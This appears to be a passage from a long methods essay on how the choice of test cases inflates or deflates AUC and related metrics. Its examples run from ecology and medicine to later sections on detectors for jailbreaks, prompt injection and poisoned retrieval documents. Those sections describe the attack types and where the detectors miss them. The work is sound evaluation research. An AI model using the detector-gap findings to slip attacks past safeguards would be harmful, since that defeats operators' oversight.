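They then sorted the cases by predicted probability into ten bins of about 1,000 cases each, and cut some bins to about 15 cases. Cutting the middle bins left mostly places where the species was almost certainly present or almost certainly absent, and raised the AUC to as high as 0.96. Cutting the outer bins left mostly uncertain places, and lowered the AUC to as low as 0.59. Someone who judged the model by AUC alone could call it excellent or poor depending on which places were included, even though its calibration did not change.

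Nearby places tend to have similar environments, so a model of a species with a small range predicts probabilities close to zero for most of the map. Jiménez-Valverde and colleagues consider this the main reason why models of rare species get higher AUCs, even when they are no better calibrated than models of common species.

The simulation sets the mix of cases directly, so it can't show how extreme the mix is on real maps. In *Pseudo-absences, pseudo-models and pseudo-niches*, Golicher, Ford and colleagues (2012) used records of 2,000 tree species in Central America and southern Mexico. Such records often list only where somebody found a species, so researchers use other points on the map as stand-ins for absences. For each species, the team fitted models to real climate data and "pseudo-models" to randomly generated maps with no biological meaning.

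When each model used one variable, AUC was almost always higher for the real climate than for the meaningless model, but when models used all seven, the meaningless model had the higher AUC in 17% of cases. AUCs for both kinds of model rose when a species had few records and they lay close together. A smooth random map can single out one small cluster of points, which makes most of the rest of the map easy to rank below it.

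Golicher and colleagues found that AUC can overstate a model's performance and also lead researchers to choose the wrong model. Easy negatives are only part of the cause. A model with seven variables can fit accidental patterns more easily than a model with one, and some of the stand-in absences may be places where the tree does grow.

### Pixels outside the picture

Image analysis can produce many easy negatives because every pixel may count as a case. For example, software that traces blood vessels in photographs of the retina classifies each pixel as vessel or non-vessel. The retina appears as a bright disc on a black background, and the black pixels outside the camera's field of view contain nothing that could be confused with a vessel. Some papers count these pixels as correctly classified negatives, and others leave them out.

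In DRIVE, a standard collection of retinal photographs, the disc showing the retina covers about 69% of each image, and the rest is black. Vessels take up about 13% of the disc, so about a third of all non-vessel pixels are outside it. If a method has an AUC of 0.96 inside the disc and scores every black pixel below every vessel pixel, its AUC over the whole image is 0.974. Accuracy also rises: software that labels every pixel as non-vessel is right for 87% of pixels in the disc and 91% in the whole image.

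Kovács and Fazekas (2022), in *A New Baseline for Retinal Vessel Segmentation*, examined more than 100 papers that used DRIVE and found that most published rankings compared scores that were not comparable. They could often work out which pixels a paper had counted from the scores themselves, because accuracy is an average of TPR and specificity weighted by the base rate. The base rate is therefore

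$$\pi = \frac{\text{specificity} - \text{accuracy}}{\text{specificity} - \text{TPR}}$$

If a paper reports a TPR of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.98, an accuracy of 0.951 implies a base rate of 13%, which fits the disc alone, while an accuracy of 0.960 implies 9%, which fits the whole image. After correcting for which pixels were counted, Kovács and Fazekas put the best accuracy inside the disc at 0.9582, about one percentage point above that of human annotators. Counting the black pixels outside the disc would raise that accuracy to roughly 0.971, an increase larger than the lead over the human annotators.

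Factories use similar software to locate scratches, stains and cracks on products. Researchers commonly report its AUC over pixels, most of which show undamaged material. In an image with a million pixels and a defect that covers 10,000 of them, an FPR of 1% means the software wrongly flags 9,900 pixels, nearly as many as the defect covers.

Counting pixels also favours large defects, which can act as easy positives. Suppose the test images contain one stain of 9,000 pixels and ten scratches of 100 pixels each. Software that finds the whole stain and none of the scratches has a TPR of 90% over pixels, but it has found only one of the eleven defects. The per-region overlap score, which became common with the MVTec AD collection of industrial images, is the share of each connected defect that the software flags, averaged over defects. In this example it would be 9%. Researchers usually report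 the area under the curve of this score against FPR, up to an FPR of 30%. That limit is loose, because in the million-pixel image it allows nearly 300,000 false-positive pixels.

Bertoldo and colleagues (2024), in *AUPIMO*, argued that near-maximum scores on both metrics had given the false impression that the standard benchmarks were nearly solved. Their alternative metric scores each defective image separately and calculates the FPR only on images of undamaged products, so pixels next to a defect no longer count as negatives. It covers FPRs from 0.001% to 0.01%, or 10 to 100 false-positive pixels per million. The many easy pixels still lower the FPR, but the limit is strict enough that a few false patches affect the score.

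### Pairs of strangers in a network

Link prediction methods forecast which members of a network will connect. Here too, most negatives are easy, because most unconnected pairs are far apart.

A network of 10,000 people with 20 friends each has about 50 million pairs of people. Each person has at most 20 × 19 = 380 friends of friends, so at most 1.9 million pairs are two steps apart, which is less than 4% of all unconnected pairs. If a method has an AUC of 0.70 when tested against friends of friends and ranks all pairs further apart below every new friendship, its overall AUC is 0.989.

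Lichtenwalter and Chawla raised this problem in *Link Prediction: Fair and Effective Evaluation* (2012), and Yang, Lichtenwalter and Chawla developed the argument in *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015). They recommended precision-recall curves instead of ROC curves, and examined predictions separately by the distance between the two members of a pair. Separating pairs by distance addresses the mix of negatives directly, while precision-recall curves do so only indirectly, by ignoring negatives that score below every positive.

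Newer benchmarks use harder negatives. In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, Poursafaei and colleagues (2022) studied networks in which the same pairs connect repeatedly, for example by exchanging messages. They built a baseline called EdgeBank that only remembers past connections and predicts that they will recur. It did surprisingly well on the usual test, which picks negative pairs at random, because two random members have seldom been in contact before. The harder test uses pairs who connected in the past but aren't connecting at the time being tested. Past connections alone don't distinguish these pairs from the positives. On this test, methods that had seemed nearly perfect did worse, and their ranking changed.

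The 2023 benchmark *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* introduced a harder test. For each true link, it uses negatives that share one member with the link and score as plausible under simple rules, such as counting common neighbours. Scores fell and the order of methods changed here too. The new test also ranks each link against its own set of negatives, so some of the change comes from this grouping.

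### How the sizes compare

The table also shows how many times more pairs the detector misorders with the harder cases than with the easier ones, because the same gain in AUC removes a larger share of errors when AUC is already high.

| Comparison | AUC, harder cases | AUC, easier cases | Ratio of errors | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presepsin, without and with healthy controls | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1.5 | Controls and trials |
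| Typical medical test, RDOR of 3.0 | 0.913 | 0.960 | 2.2 | Patients, controls and studies |
| GQE on Reddit queries | 0.645 | 0.948 | 7 | Negatives only |
| Simulated species model | 0.59 | 0.96 | 10 | Mix of cases only |
| GQE on biomedical queries | 0.743 | 0.989 | 23 | Negatives only |

The row for a typical medical test is rougher than the others because it uses the conversion from DOR to AUC. The GQE rows, which come from the knowledge-graph comparison described earlier, are the cleanest measurements in the table because neither the method nor the positives changed. The species simulation is just as clean but deliberately extreme. The two medical rows compare different studies, which may also have differed in their equipment, thresholds and reference tests. Statistical adjustment removes such differences only as far as the original papers reported them, and Rutjes's team found the reporting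 poor in most of them.

Some large effects are not in the table because they were measured with other metrics. The dipstick's TPR fell from 92% to 56% within a single clinic. When Hamill and Juras rescored the rain forecasts separately by local climate, the forecasts' apparent skill fell by about a third.

The effects measured in medicine may be smaller because easy cases make up a smaller share of the negatives, so they don't show that medical tests are less sensitive to the choice of cases. A medical study with a control group often has about as many controls as patients, and even if every healthy control is easy, healthy controls may be only a third or a half of the negatives. In a large network, more than 95% of randomly drawn negatives can be easy, and the mixture formula then allows the error to shrink by a factor of 20 or more.

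## Which cases should be excluded?

In the spring of 1884, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day, he declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the season's results:

| Finley's forecast | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
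|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley measured his success by the share of correct forecasts, which comes to (28 + 2,680) / 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have been right 98.2% of the time by forecasting no tornado on all 2,803 occasions.

Gilbert objected to treating forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult when tornadoes are so rare. His "ratio of verification" leaves out the 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado and divides the hits by all the remaining forecasts, which gives 28 / (28 + 72 + 23) = 0.228. Later meteorologists reinvented this ratio at least twice, as the threat score and the critical success index. Gilbert thought it fell far short of a fair measure because its value depends on how common the event is. He therefore subtracted the average number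 of hits from random forecasts, 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8, from the top and bottom of the fraction, which gives 0.216. Hamill and Juras used this measure, now called the equitable threat score, for rain forecasts.

Finley did have an argument for counting every forecast. He held that forecasting unfavourable conditions took careful study too, which is plausible on a stormy day but not on a calm one. H. A. Hazen, who joined the debate in 1887, distinguished between any day of the year and the 50 "special days" on which tornadoes are very likely. If a forecaster can recognise a special day from the weather map in advance, the forecasts for those days are candidate cases. Suppose that 500 of Finley's forecasts were for special days, including every forecast of a tornado and every tornado that occurred:

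| Measure | All 2,803 forecasts | 500 forecasts for special days |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 96.6% | 81.0% |
| Share correct if Finley had never forecast a tornado | 98.2% | 89.8% |
| TPR minus FPR | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Odds ratio | 45 | 6.4 |
| Gilbert's ratio | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Gilbert's ratio, corrected for chance | 0.216 | 0.158 |

Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, takes the odds ratio of 45 as evidence that Finley had real skill, since forecasts unrelated to the weather would have an odds ratio of 1. On the special days, the odds ratio would be much lower, though still well above 1. Only Gilbert's uncorrected ratio stays the same, because the forecasts that drop out are all correct forecasts of no tornado, which are not part of its calculation.

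Gilbert's ratio works as a metric, but not as a rule for excluding cases. If we removed all 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado from the test, the only negatives left would be the 72 false alarms, so the FPR would be 1. The AUC of Finley's yes-or-no forecasts would fall from 0.76 to 0.27, worse than guessing.

### All traffic or candidate cases only?

One view is that a test set should cover all the kinds of cases people will use the detector on, including the easy ones. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, warn that a medical test's measured accuracy may not apply to other groups of patients or other settings. Likewise, if the chat company leaves recipe replies out of its test set, the measured FPR won't predict how many alarms its reviewers will get from a service full of recipes.

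The opposing view is that a test should contain only candidate cases, because only they separate good methods from bad. The political scientists Mahoney and Goertz (2004) defend a version of this in *The Possibility Principle*, advising researchers to choose only negative cases in which the outcome was possible. They point out that a famous study of social revolutions never considered the United States in 1900, although no revolution happened there. Nearly any theory of revolution would correctly predict that, so the case can't help researchers choose between theories.

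"Possible" is hard to apply when outcomes are only more or less likely. *Appendix F*, which describes how a later study chose its negative cases, adapts the principle because the study's hypotheses were probabilistic. Detectors raise the same difficulty because almost no reply is certain to be harmless before someone reads it. The company therefore has to decide how unlikely harm must be before it excludes a reply.

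A test on all traffic measures what users will experience, while a test on candidate cases measures how well a method handles cases that are hard to tell apart, so neither can replace the other. For example, detector A would do better in a test on chemistry-safety replies alone, even though detector B did better for the recipe-heavy service. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician who criticised both Finley and Gilbert, thought the real mistake was to average the success rates of unlike classes of forecasts. By his reasoning, the company should report the results on recipe replies and safety replies separately. Anyone who needs a combined AUC can then calculate it with the mixture formula.

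### Two detectors in a row

Both questions come up when a system has two stages. Suppose the company's assistant writes a million replies a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A fast detector reads all of them and passes the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate detector.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| First detector passes on | 950 | 19,980 |
| Second detector flags | 855 | 999 |

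The second detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on the replies it receives, and an engineer who wants to improve it needs these figures. The whole system has a TPR of 85.5% and an FPR of 0.1%. A manager deciding whether the system is good enough needs the whole-system figures, because the first detector misses 50 harmful replies that never reach the second.

Testing the second detector on all traffic would give it credit for the 979,020 harmless replies that the first detector has already cleared. Suppose two candidate models for the second stage have AUCs of 0.90 and 0.96 on the replies that reach it. If both score all the cleared replies below every harmful one, adding those replies to the test raises the AUCs to 0.998 and 0.999.

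The second detector's results also depend on the first detector's threshold. If the company lowers that threshold, more replies reach the second detector, and many of the added ones are probably easy negatives. The second detector's FPR would then fall even though the detector hasn't changed. Published results for a second detector therefore need to include which first detector was used and its threshold.

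### What makes an exclusion rule sound?

Suppose the company tests only on replies that name a substance from a fixed list of chemicals. Whether this rule is sound depends on how the company chose it and what it reports.

The company should settle the rule before anyone sees results. G. E. Curtis rescored Finley's forecasts for June 1885 and found a ratio of verification of only 0.21. When he combined adjacent districts, in case the original ones were too small, the ratio rose to 0.40. Curtis was investigating the low score and gave both numbers, but someone who could define a case after seeing the scores could have published only the 0.40.

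The rule must also ignore each case's label and its score from the detector under test. If the rule used that score, two detectors could be tested on different cases, as they would if the company dropped every negative that scored below 0.3. A rule that ignores labels may still remove far more negatives than positives, as a good list of chemicals should. It may also use a score from another detector, as in a two-stage system, as long as all the compared detectors are tested on the same cases.

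A third condition is that the company can apply the rule in deployment, where nobody knows the labels. "Leave out replies on which our annotators disagreed" fails this condition because annotators haven't labeled the new replies. "Leave out replies that name no listed chemical" meets it, but the company must then count the harmful replies that the list misses. Suppose 30 of 200 harmful replies use slang names and are left out of the test. A detector that finds 90% of the other 170 finds 153. If the company also uses the list as a filter in deployment, the TPR over all harmful replies is 153/200, or 76.5%.

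Finally, the company should report how many positives and negatives the rule removed. Readers need the number of positives for the last calculation. They can use the number of negatives to find w in the mixture formula and then estimate the AUC on the full population.

### Ambiguous cases

In 1892, Hazen argued that a proper weather forecast excluded both "certainties", where there was little or no doubt, and "guesses", where doubt predominated. Excluding certainties lowers a score because they are easy, and excluding guesses raises it.

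Suppose 60% of the negatives in a test are clear and 40% are ambiguous, and a detector has an AUC of 0.95 on the clear ones and 0.60 on the ambiguous ones. Its AUC over all the negatives is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81. If the researchers drop the ambiguous negatives, the AUC rises to 0.95, and the share of misordered pairs falls from 19% to 5%. The FPR can change by a larger factor. If the detector flags 2% of clear negatives and 30% of ambiguous ones, its FPR is 13.2% overall but 2% when the ambiguous ones are excluded.

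Excluding ambiguous cases is defensible, and some tests of deception detectors do it. If competent annotators can't agree on whether a reply is harmful, its label may be little better than random, and even an excellent detector will seem to get many of these cases wrong. The low AUC on ambiguous cases then comes partly from the labels. But the detector will still encounter these cases in use, and will have to flag them or let them pass.

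Researchers can show how much disputed labels affect the AUC by calculating it with those cases counted as negatives, excluded, and counted as positives. Suppose annotators disagree about the case that scored 0.7 in the seven-case example. The AUC is 0.75 if the case stays a negative, 0.889 if it is excluded, and 0.917 if it counts as a positive. With a range this wide, readers would want to know what the dispute was about. If the three values were close, the disagreement wouldn't matter much.

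### When only flagged cases have labels

Labeling cases costs money, and in medicine it may require surgery. Doctors therefore tend to check the diagnosis in patients who tested positive and leave most of the others unchecked. If researchers then evaluate the test only on patients with a confirmed diagnosis, the sample depends partly on the test's own results. The resulting error is called verification bias.

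Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a TPR of 91%. It was normal in 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, so its specificity was 58%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had a biopsy, compared with three quarters of those with abnormal scans, so the count leaves out most of the missed cancers.

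Begg and Greenes proposed a correction in 1983. It assumes that the patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as the patients with the same scan result who had one. Two thirds of the biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans should have it. After normal scans the share was one in eight, which makes 50 of 400. In general,

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{n_1 p_1}{n_1 p_1 + n_0 p_0}$$

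where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged cases, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of positives among those with labels. The corrected TPR is 67/117, or 57%, and the corrected specificity is 350/383, or 91%. A scan that seemed to find nearly every cancer but raise many false alarms in fact misses many cancers and raises few false alarms.

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applies the correction to a breast cancer test that examines cells drawn through a needle. The correction lowered the TPR from 97% to 86% and hardly changed specificity. Like the conventional analysis, the corrected figures leave out samples that the test rated "suspect", so they may still be too favourable.

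The method works only if, among patients with the same scan result, the choice of whom to biopsy is unrelated to who has cancer. Suppose doctors biopsied 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans because those 40 had worrying symptoms, and only 2% of the other 360 have cancer. Then about 12 of the 400 have cancer instead of 50, and the scan's TPR is 85% instead of 57%. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the assumption can't be tested with the data at hand. They recommend recording whatever might influence the choice, such as symptoms, so that a statistical model can use it to estimate the missing diagnoses.

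### Does verification bias change AUC?

The correction changed the scan's TPR and specificity a great deal, but their average, which is the AUC of a yes-or-no test, only fell from 0.746 to 0.742. The odds ratio stayed at 14, because checking only a tenth of the normal scans reduces the counts of missed cancers and correct negatives by the same factor, which cancels out. Checking more of one group than the other therefore moves the operating point along much the same ROC curve.

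Diamond (1991) also found in simulations that AUC stayed within 2% of its true value in most circumstances when the test result influenced which patients had their diagnosis checked. This is a point in favour of AUC, but the result can't hold when nobody checks any case below a threshold. In the seven-case example, labelling only the cases that score 0.4 or more lowers the AUC from 0.75 to 0.5.

The corrected AUC can also be very imprecise. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients with a true AUC of 0.750, in which about 10% had their diagnosis checked, mostly those with high scores. In five repetitions on the same patients, the corrected AUC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. In each repetition, between zero and four of the checked patients with below-average scores had the disease, and the correction scales up those few cases to represent everyone who wasn't checked. Over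 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of corrected AUCs ran from 0.577 to 0.860. Cronin and Vickers compare this precision with that of a study of 100 patients with complete diagnoses.

Checking more patients doesn't help if too few of them have low scores. In another simulation, 60% of patients had their diagnosis checked, but almost none of those with low scores did, and the range was still 0.552 to 0.819. The range was narrower, 0.677 to 0.820, when only 10% were checked but they were spread more evenly over the scores.

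A single patient can substantially change a published AUC. A 2003 study of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer, reported a corrected AUC of 0.86 for men under 60. Cronin and Vickers calculated that it would have been 0.78 if one more biopsy had found cancer in a man with a low PSA level. *Lowdown on PSA levels* (Karr, 2003) reported that the same study proposed a lower biopsy threshold, on the grounds that the usual one may miss up to 82% of cancers in men under 60. Any such figure depends on how many cancers there are below the threshold, where few men have biopsies.

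The chat company would have the same problem. Its two-stage system leaves about 998,000 replies a day unflagged, and 145 of them are harmful. If the company labels a random 1,000 of these, only about one sample in seven will contain a harmful reply. The true TPR is 85.5%, but the company would estimate 100% from a sample with no harmful replies and 46% from a sample with one.

The company would do better to label 1,000 of the replies that the first detector sent to the second and the second cleared. There are about 19,000 of these, 95 of them harmful, so the sample should contain about five harmful replies. But this measures only the second detector's misses. The 50 harmful replies that the first detector missed are scattered among 979,000 others, and no affordable random sample will find many of them. Naaktgeboren, de Groot and colleagues (2016), in *Anticipating missing reference standard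 data when planning diagnostic accuracy studies*, advise planning for missing diagnoses when designing a study. The company could do this by writing some harmful replies and checking how many get past the first detector, although invented replies may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

Another shortcut is to label unflagged cases with a cheaper method. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of whether patients who can fully straighten an injured elbow can safely skip an X-ray. Patients who couldn't straighten it had an X-ray, while most of the others got a telephone call a week or so later, which can miss a fracture that an X-ray would show. However, 181 patients who could straighten their elbow happened to have an X-ray anyway. A correction based on these 181 put the fracture-free share of patients who could straighten their elbow below the 97% that doctors wanted for ruling out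 a fracture. A company takes a similar risk if it has people read flagged replies but lets another model label the rest.

### When selection narrows the range

Selecting cases by one score can make another score look weak. Entrance tests, for example, may predict grades well among everyone who applies to a university but poorly among the students it admits, whose test scores all fall in a narrow range. Statisticians call this restriction of range. It affects a second-stage detector whenever its scores correlate with those of the first-stage detector.

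The scores from the simulated species model make the effect easy to calculate. They lie between 0 and 1, half of the cases are positive, and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Suppose a first detector produces these scores and passes on every case above 0.5, which means 75% of positives and 25% of negatives. Its own AUC among the cases it passes on is

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \frac{2(1+u)}{3}\,(2u-u^2)\,du = \frac{13}{18} \approx 0.72$$

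where u is the position of a score between the threshold (0) and the maximum (1). The fraction is the density of the positives, and the bracket is the share of negatives that score lower.

Now suppose a second detector has an AUC of 0.78 on the cases that reach it. The first detector's AUC on those same cases is 0.72, so the second detector ranks them better. The company might still reject the second detector if it compared 0.78 with the first detector's published AUC of 0.83, which was computed on all cases.

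If the second detector copied the first one's scores, its AUC on these cases would also be 0.72, and it would add nothing. A detector with an AUC below 0.72 might still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. The company can test this by combining the two scores and checking whether the combination ranks the passed-on cases better than the first score does alone.

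## How do benign test cases change results for detectors of harmful content?

Most of what people write to a chatbot is harmless, so nearly all the inputs to a deployed detector of harmful content are negatives. Researchers call these cases benign and take them from three main kinds of collection.

Curated instruction datasets, such as Dolly and Alpaca, contain requests that people or language models wrote for training chatbots. Most are clear and about everyday subjects, which makes them easy negatives. Collections of real chats, such as WildChat and ToxicChat, also contain prompts that are long, confused, rude or close to a forbidden subject. These collections resemble deployment traffic more closely, but some real users ask for harmful things, so evaluators have to separate the benign prompts from the rest.

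OR-Bench, XSTest and NotInject supply hard negatives, which are benign prompts that look harmful. Developers use OR-Bench and XSTest to find chatbots that refuse too much, with prompts such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. NotInject's prompts contain words such as "ignore" or "system", which are common in attacks that try to override a chatbot's instructions.

It is less clear whether a test should include harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a chatbot's safety training), because that depends on who uses the service. Few people ask for gardening advice that way, so one could treat such requests as non-candidates. But novelists and players of role-playing games do write elaborate fictional set-ups, and a detector that flags all of them is responding to style instead of harm.

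### Harmless comments that mention a group

Detectors confused harmless text with harmful text long before chatbots were common. The toxic-comment detectors that Borkan and colleagues tested in 2019 often gave high scores to harmless comments because they mentioned a group of people. To measure this, Borkan and colleagues divided comments into those that mention a given identity term (the subgroup) and all others (the background). There are then two kinds of positives and two kinds of negatives, which make four AUCs:

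| | Harmless comments with the term | Harmless comments without it |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments with the term | Subgroup AUC | BNSP AUC |
| Toxic comments without it | BPSN AUC | Background only |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", and BNSP for "background negative, subgroup positive". The early Jigsaw detector's AUC of 0.43 for the word "homosexual" was a BPSN AUC. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) explains that a low BPSN AUC means the model confuses harmless comments that mention the term with hateful comments that don't.

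If few comments mention the term, the three AUCs that involve it have little effect on the pooled AUC, so Borkan and colleagues report them separately.

With many groups, somebody has to combine the AUCs again. *HateXplain* (2020), a collection of posts for testing hate-speech detectors, does so for ten communities with a power mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

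where $m_s$ is the AUC for community s and N is the number of communities. If p is negative, the lowest AUCs count most. For two communities with AUCs of 0.9 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.70, but the power mean with p = −5 is 0.57.

These metrics are now mainly of historical interest because they were made for comment classifiers and need a list of terms in advance. But comparing attacks with NotInject prompts applies the idea behind BPSN AUC, with words such as "ignore" in place of identity terms.

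### A threshold set on the wrong prompts

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of using curated prompts to set a detector's threshold. They tested four jailbreak detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) that read a language model's internal states or gradients. MTK looks at which of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious, are closest to a new prompt inside the model. They also tested a baseline detector that used only perplexity, a measure of how unusual a piece of text is.

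Each detector was tested with each of four language models against twelve families of published jailbreaks. The models have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems.

Tehabsim and colleagues first set each threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly. On Dolly prompts that they had held back, MTK's FPR on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%. On 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, the FPRs were mostly much higher:

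| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.236 | 0.116 | 0.272 | 0.252 |
| Linear probe | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.166 | 0.164 |
| GradSafe | 0.078 | 0.110 | 0.304 | 0.260 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.026 | 0.098 |
| Perplexity | 0.162 | 0.122 | 0.138 | 0.174 |

On a service with 100,000 harmless prompts a day, an operator might plan for 5,000 false alarms from MTK, but MTK would raise 27,200 with Mistral. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would rarely push the FPR above about 9%. On WildChat, the FPR was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. Removing the WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak hardly changed this.

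HiddenDetect's FPR of 2.6% on Mistral is the only one in the table within the 5% limit, but the detector flagged few inputs of any kind there and found only 3.7% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families.

Dolly prompts give a low threshold because they score lower than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, another reason is that 300 of their 800 benign reference prompts come from Dolly, so other Dolly prompts resemble the detectors' own benign examples. Thresholds set on ToxicChat and tested on WildChat, or vice versa, worked better than thresholds set on Dolly and tested on either.

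### Why a new threshold did not restore coverage

Tehabsim and colleagues then set the thresholds again, this time on ToxicChat prompts. MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, depending on the model, but its average TPR over the twelve families also fell, from 0.965 to 0.570 on Llama-2 and from 0.933 to 0.742 on Llama-3.

The TPR fell because the new threshold is higher, and MTK now misses attacks that score between the old and new thresholds. Its earlier TPR of 0.965 on Llama-2 came with an FPR of 0.236. Both operating points lie on the same ROC curve, and changing the threshold can't improve that curve.

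The average also hides large differences between families. For the SAA family, MTK had an AUC of 0.942 on Llama-2. It found 11.4% of these attacks at an FPR of 0.054 and all of them at an FPR of 0.076. With 500 benign prompts, those rates correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms, so about 89% of the attacks have scores in a band that contains only 11 benign prompts.

AUC is 1 minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each positive's score. Most SAA attacks fall in this band, where the FPR is between 0.054 and 0.076, so the AUC must be between 0.93 and 0.95 whatever the exact scores. If attack and benign scores had formed two bell curves of equal width with the same AUC, the TPR at an FPR of 0.054 would have been 0.73 instead of 0.114.

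The scores were so close together that a slightly different sample of benign prompts could have moved the threshold from one side of the band to the other. The failure on Llama-3 was more stable. The AUC for SAA there was 0.918, and the TPR was 0.002.

All the prompts in the published SAA data contain the same underlying request, which might explain why their scores are so similar. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore applied the same attack to 850 different requests. MTK still detected only 11.2% of the resulting prompts on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, so the repeated request can't explain the low TPRs.

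Other detectors had similar gaps. Of the 16 combinations of four detectors and four models, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 0.20 at the 5% setting. Average AUCs were as high as 0.962, but the highest average TPR at the stricter 1% setting was 0.416.

The choice of reference prompts also changes MTK's results. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious reference prompts with examples like SAA, its TPR for SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.002 to 1.000, while its average TPR for the other eleven families fell from 0.785 to 0.727. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered the TPR for SAA from 0.438 to 0.324 and the average for the others from 0.472 to 0.095. Tuning the detector to one family can therefore make it worse on the others, and a test that contains only that family won't show this.

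The study counts attack prompts whether or not the model would have given a harmful answer, and it assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Some of the detectors were modified from their published versions. These limits don't affect the main comparison, in which the same detector had very different FPRs on two sets of benign prompts.

### Three tests for prompt injection

Prompt injection is text written to replace the instructions a chatbot's operator or user gave it. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three other collections, each half attacks and half benign prompts. The first combined harmful requests from HarmBench with Alpaca instructions, the second combined injection attacks with NotInject prompts, and the third was a ready-made injection benchmark from Qualifire.

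The table gives AUCs averaged over three training runs. TF-IDF uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt. The second detector also checks for phrases typical of attacks. BGE represents a prompt's meaning as a list of numbers. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are language models that Akinrele and Gowda trained for the task.

| Detector | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|
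| TF-IDF | 0.673 | 0.923 | 0.743 |
| TF-IDF with phrase checks | 0.739 | 0.778 | 0.672 |
| BGE | 0.828 | 0.647 | 0.803 |
| RoBERTa | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.840 |
| DeBERTa | 0.854 | 0.878 | 0.815 |

TF-IDF was the worst of the five on the first test and the best on the second. BGE scored 0.155 higher than TF-IDF on the first test and 0.276 lower on the second. At a false positive rate of 5%, BGE detected 41% of attacks in the first test and 10% in the second.

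These changes can't be attributed to the hard negatives alone, because the attacks changed as well. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that TF-IDF did well on the second test because those attacks use very distinctive wording. Separating the two causes would require testing each set of attacks against each set of benign prompts, which would give nine AUCs per detector. The study reports three of the nine, and the other six can't be calculated from them.

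Comparing TF-IDF with and without the phrase checks is cleaner, because each test used the same attacks and benign prompts for both versions. The checks raised the AUC by 0.066 when the benign prompts were ordinary instructions, but lowered it by 0.145 when they were NotInject prompts, which contain suspicious words by design.

Results for LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, also varied between tests. At an FPR of 5%, it found 33% of attacks on Qualifire, 21% on the first test and 0.3% on the second. DeBERTa's results on the second test varied between training runs even with fixed test cases. At the same FPR, it found 60% of attacks on average, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

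### Poisoned documents that give themselves away

A test that looks hard can be easy if the positives differ from the negatives in some way unrelated to harm. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and an attacker may plant "poisoned" documents to make them give false answers. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) tested ten filters for such documents on general, medical, financial and legal collections. In the standard tests, every poisoned document contained the test question word for word. In some collections, length also distinguished the poisoned documents from the others.

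The usefulness of length for detecting poisoned documents depends largely on the benign documents. The poisoned documents had median lengths of 37, 42 and 46 words in the general, medical and financial collections. A crude detector that ranks shorter documents as more suspicious had an AUC of 0.806 in the general collection, where benign documents vary widely in length. Its AUC was 1.000 in the medical collection, where benign documents are longer, and 0.098 in the financial collection, where poisoned documents tended to be longer than benign ones.

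Kumar and Sahaym then removed these clues while keeping the false claims. In the general collection, they deleted only the question from the poisoned documents. The AUC of RAGuard, a published filter, fell from 0.953 to 0.758. At the filter's own threshold, the TPR fell from 81% to 24%, while the FPR stayed at about 6%. The filter and the benign collection were the same, so deleting the question accounts for the drop.

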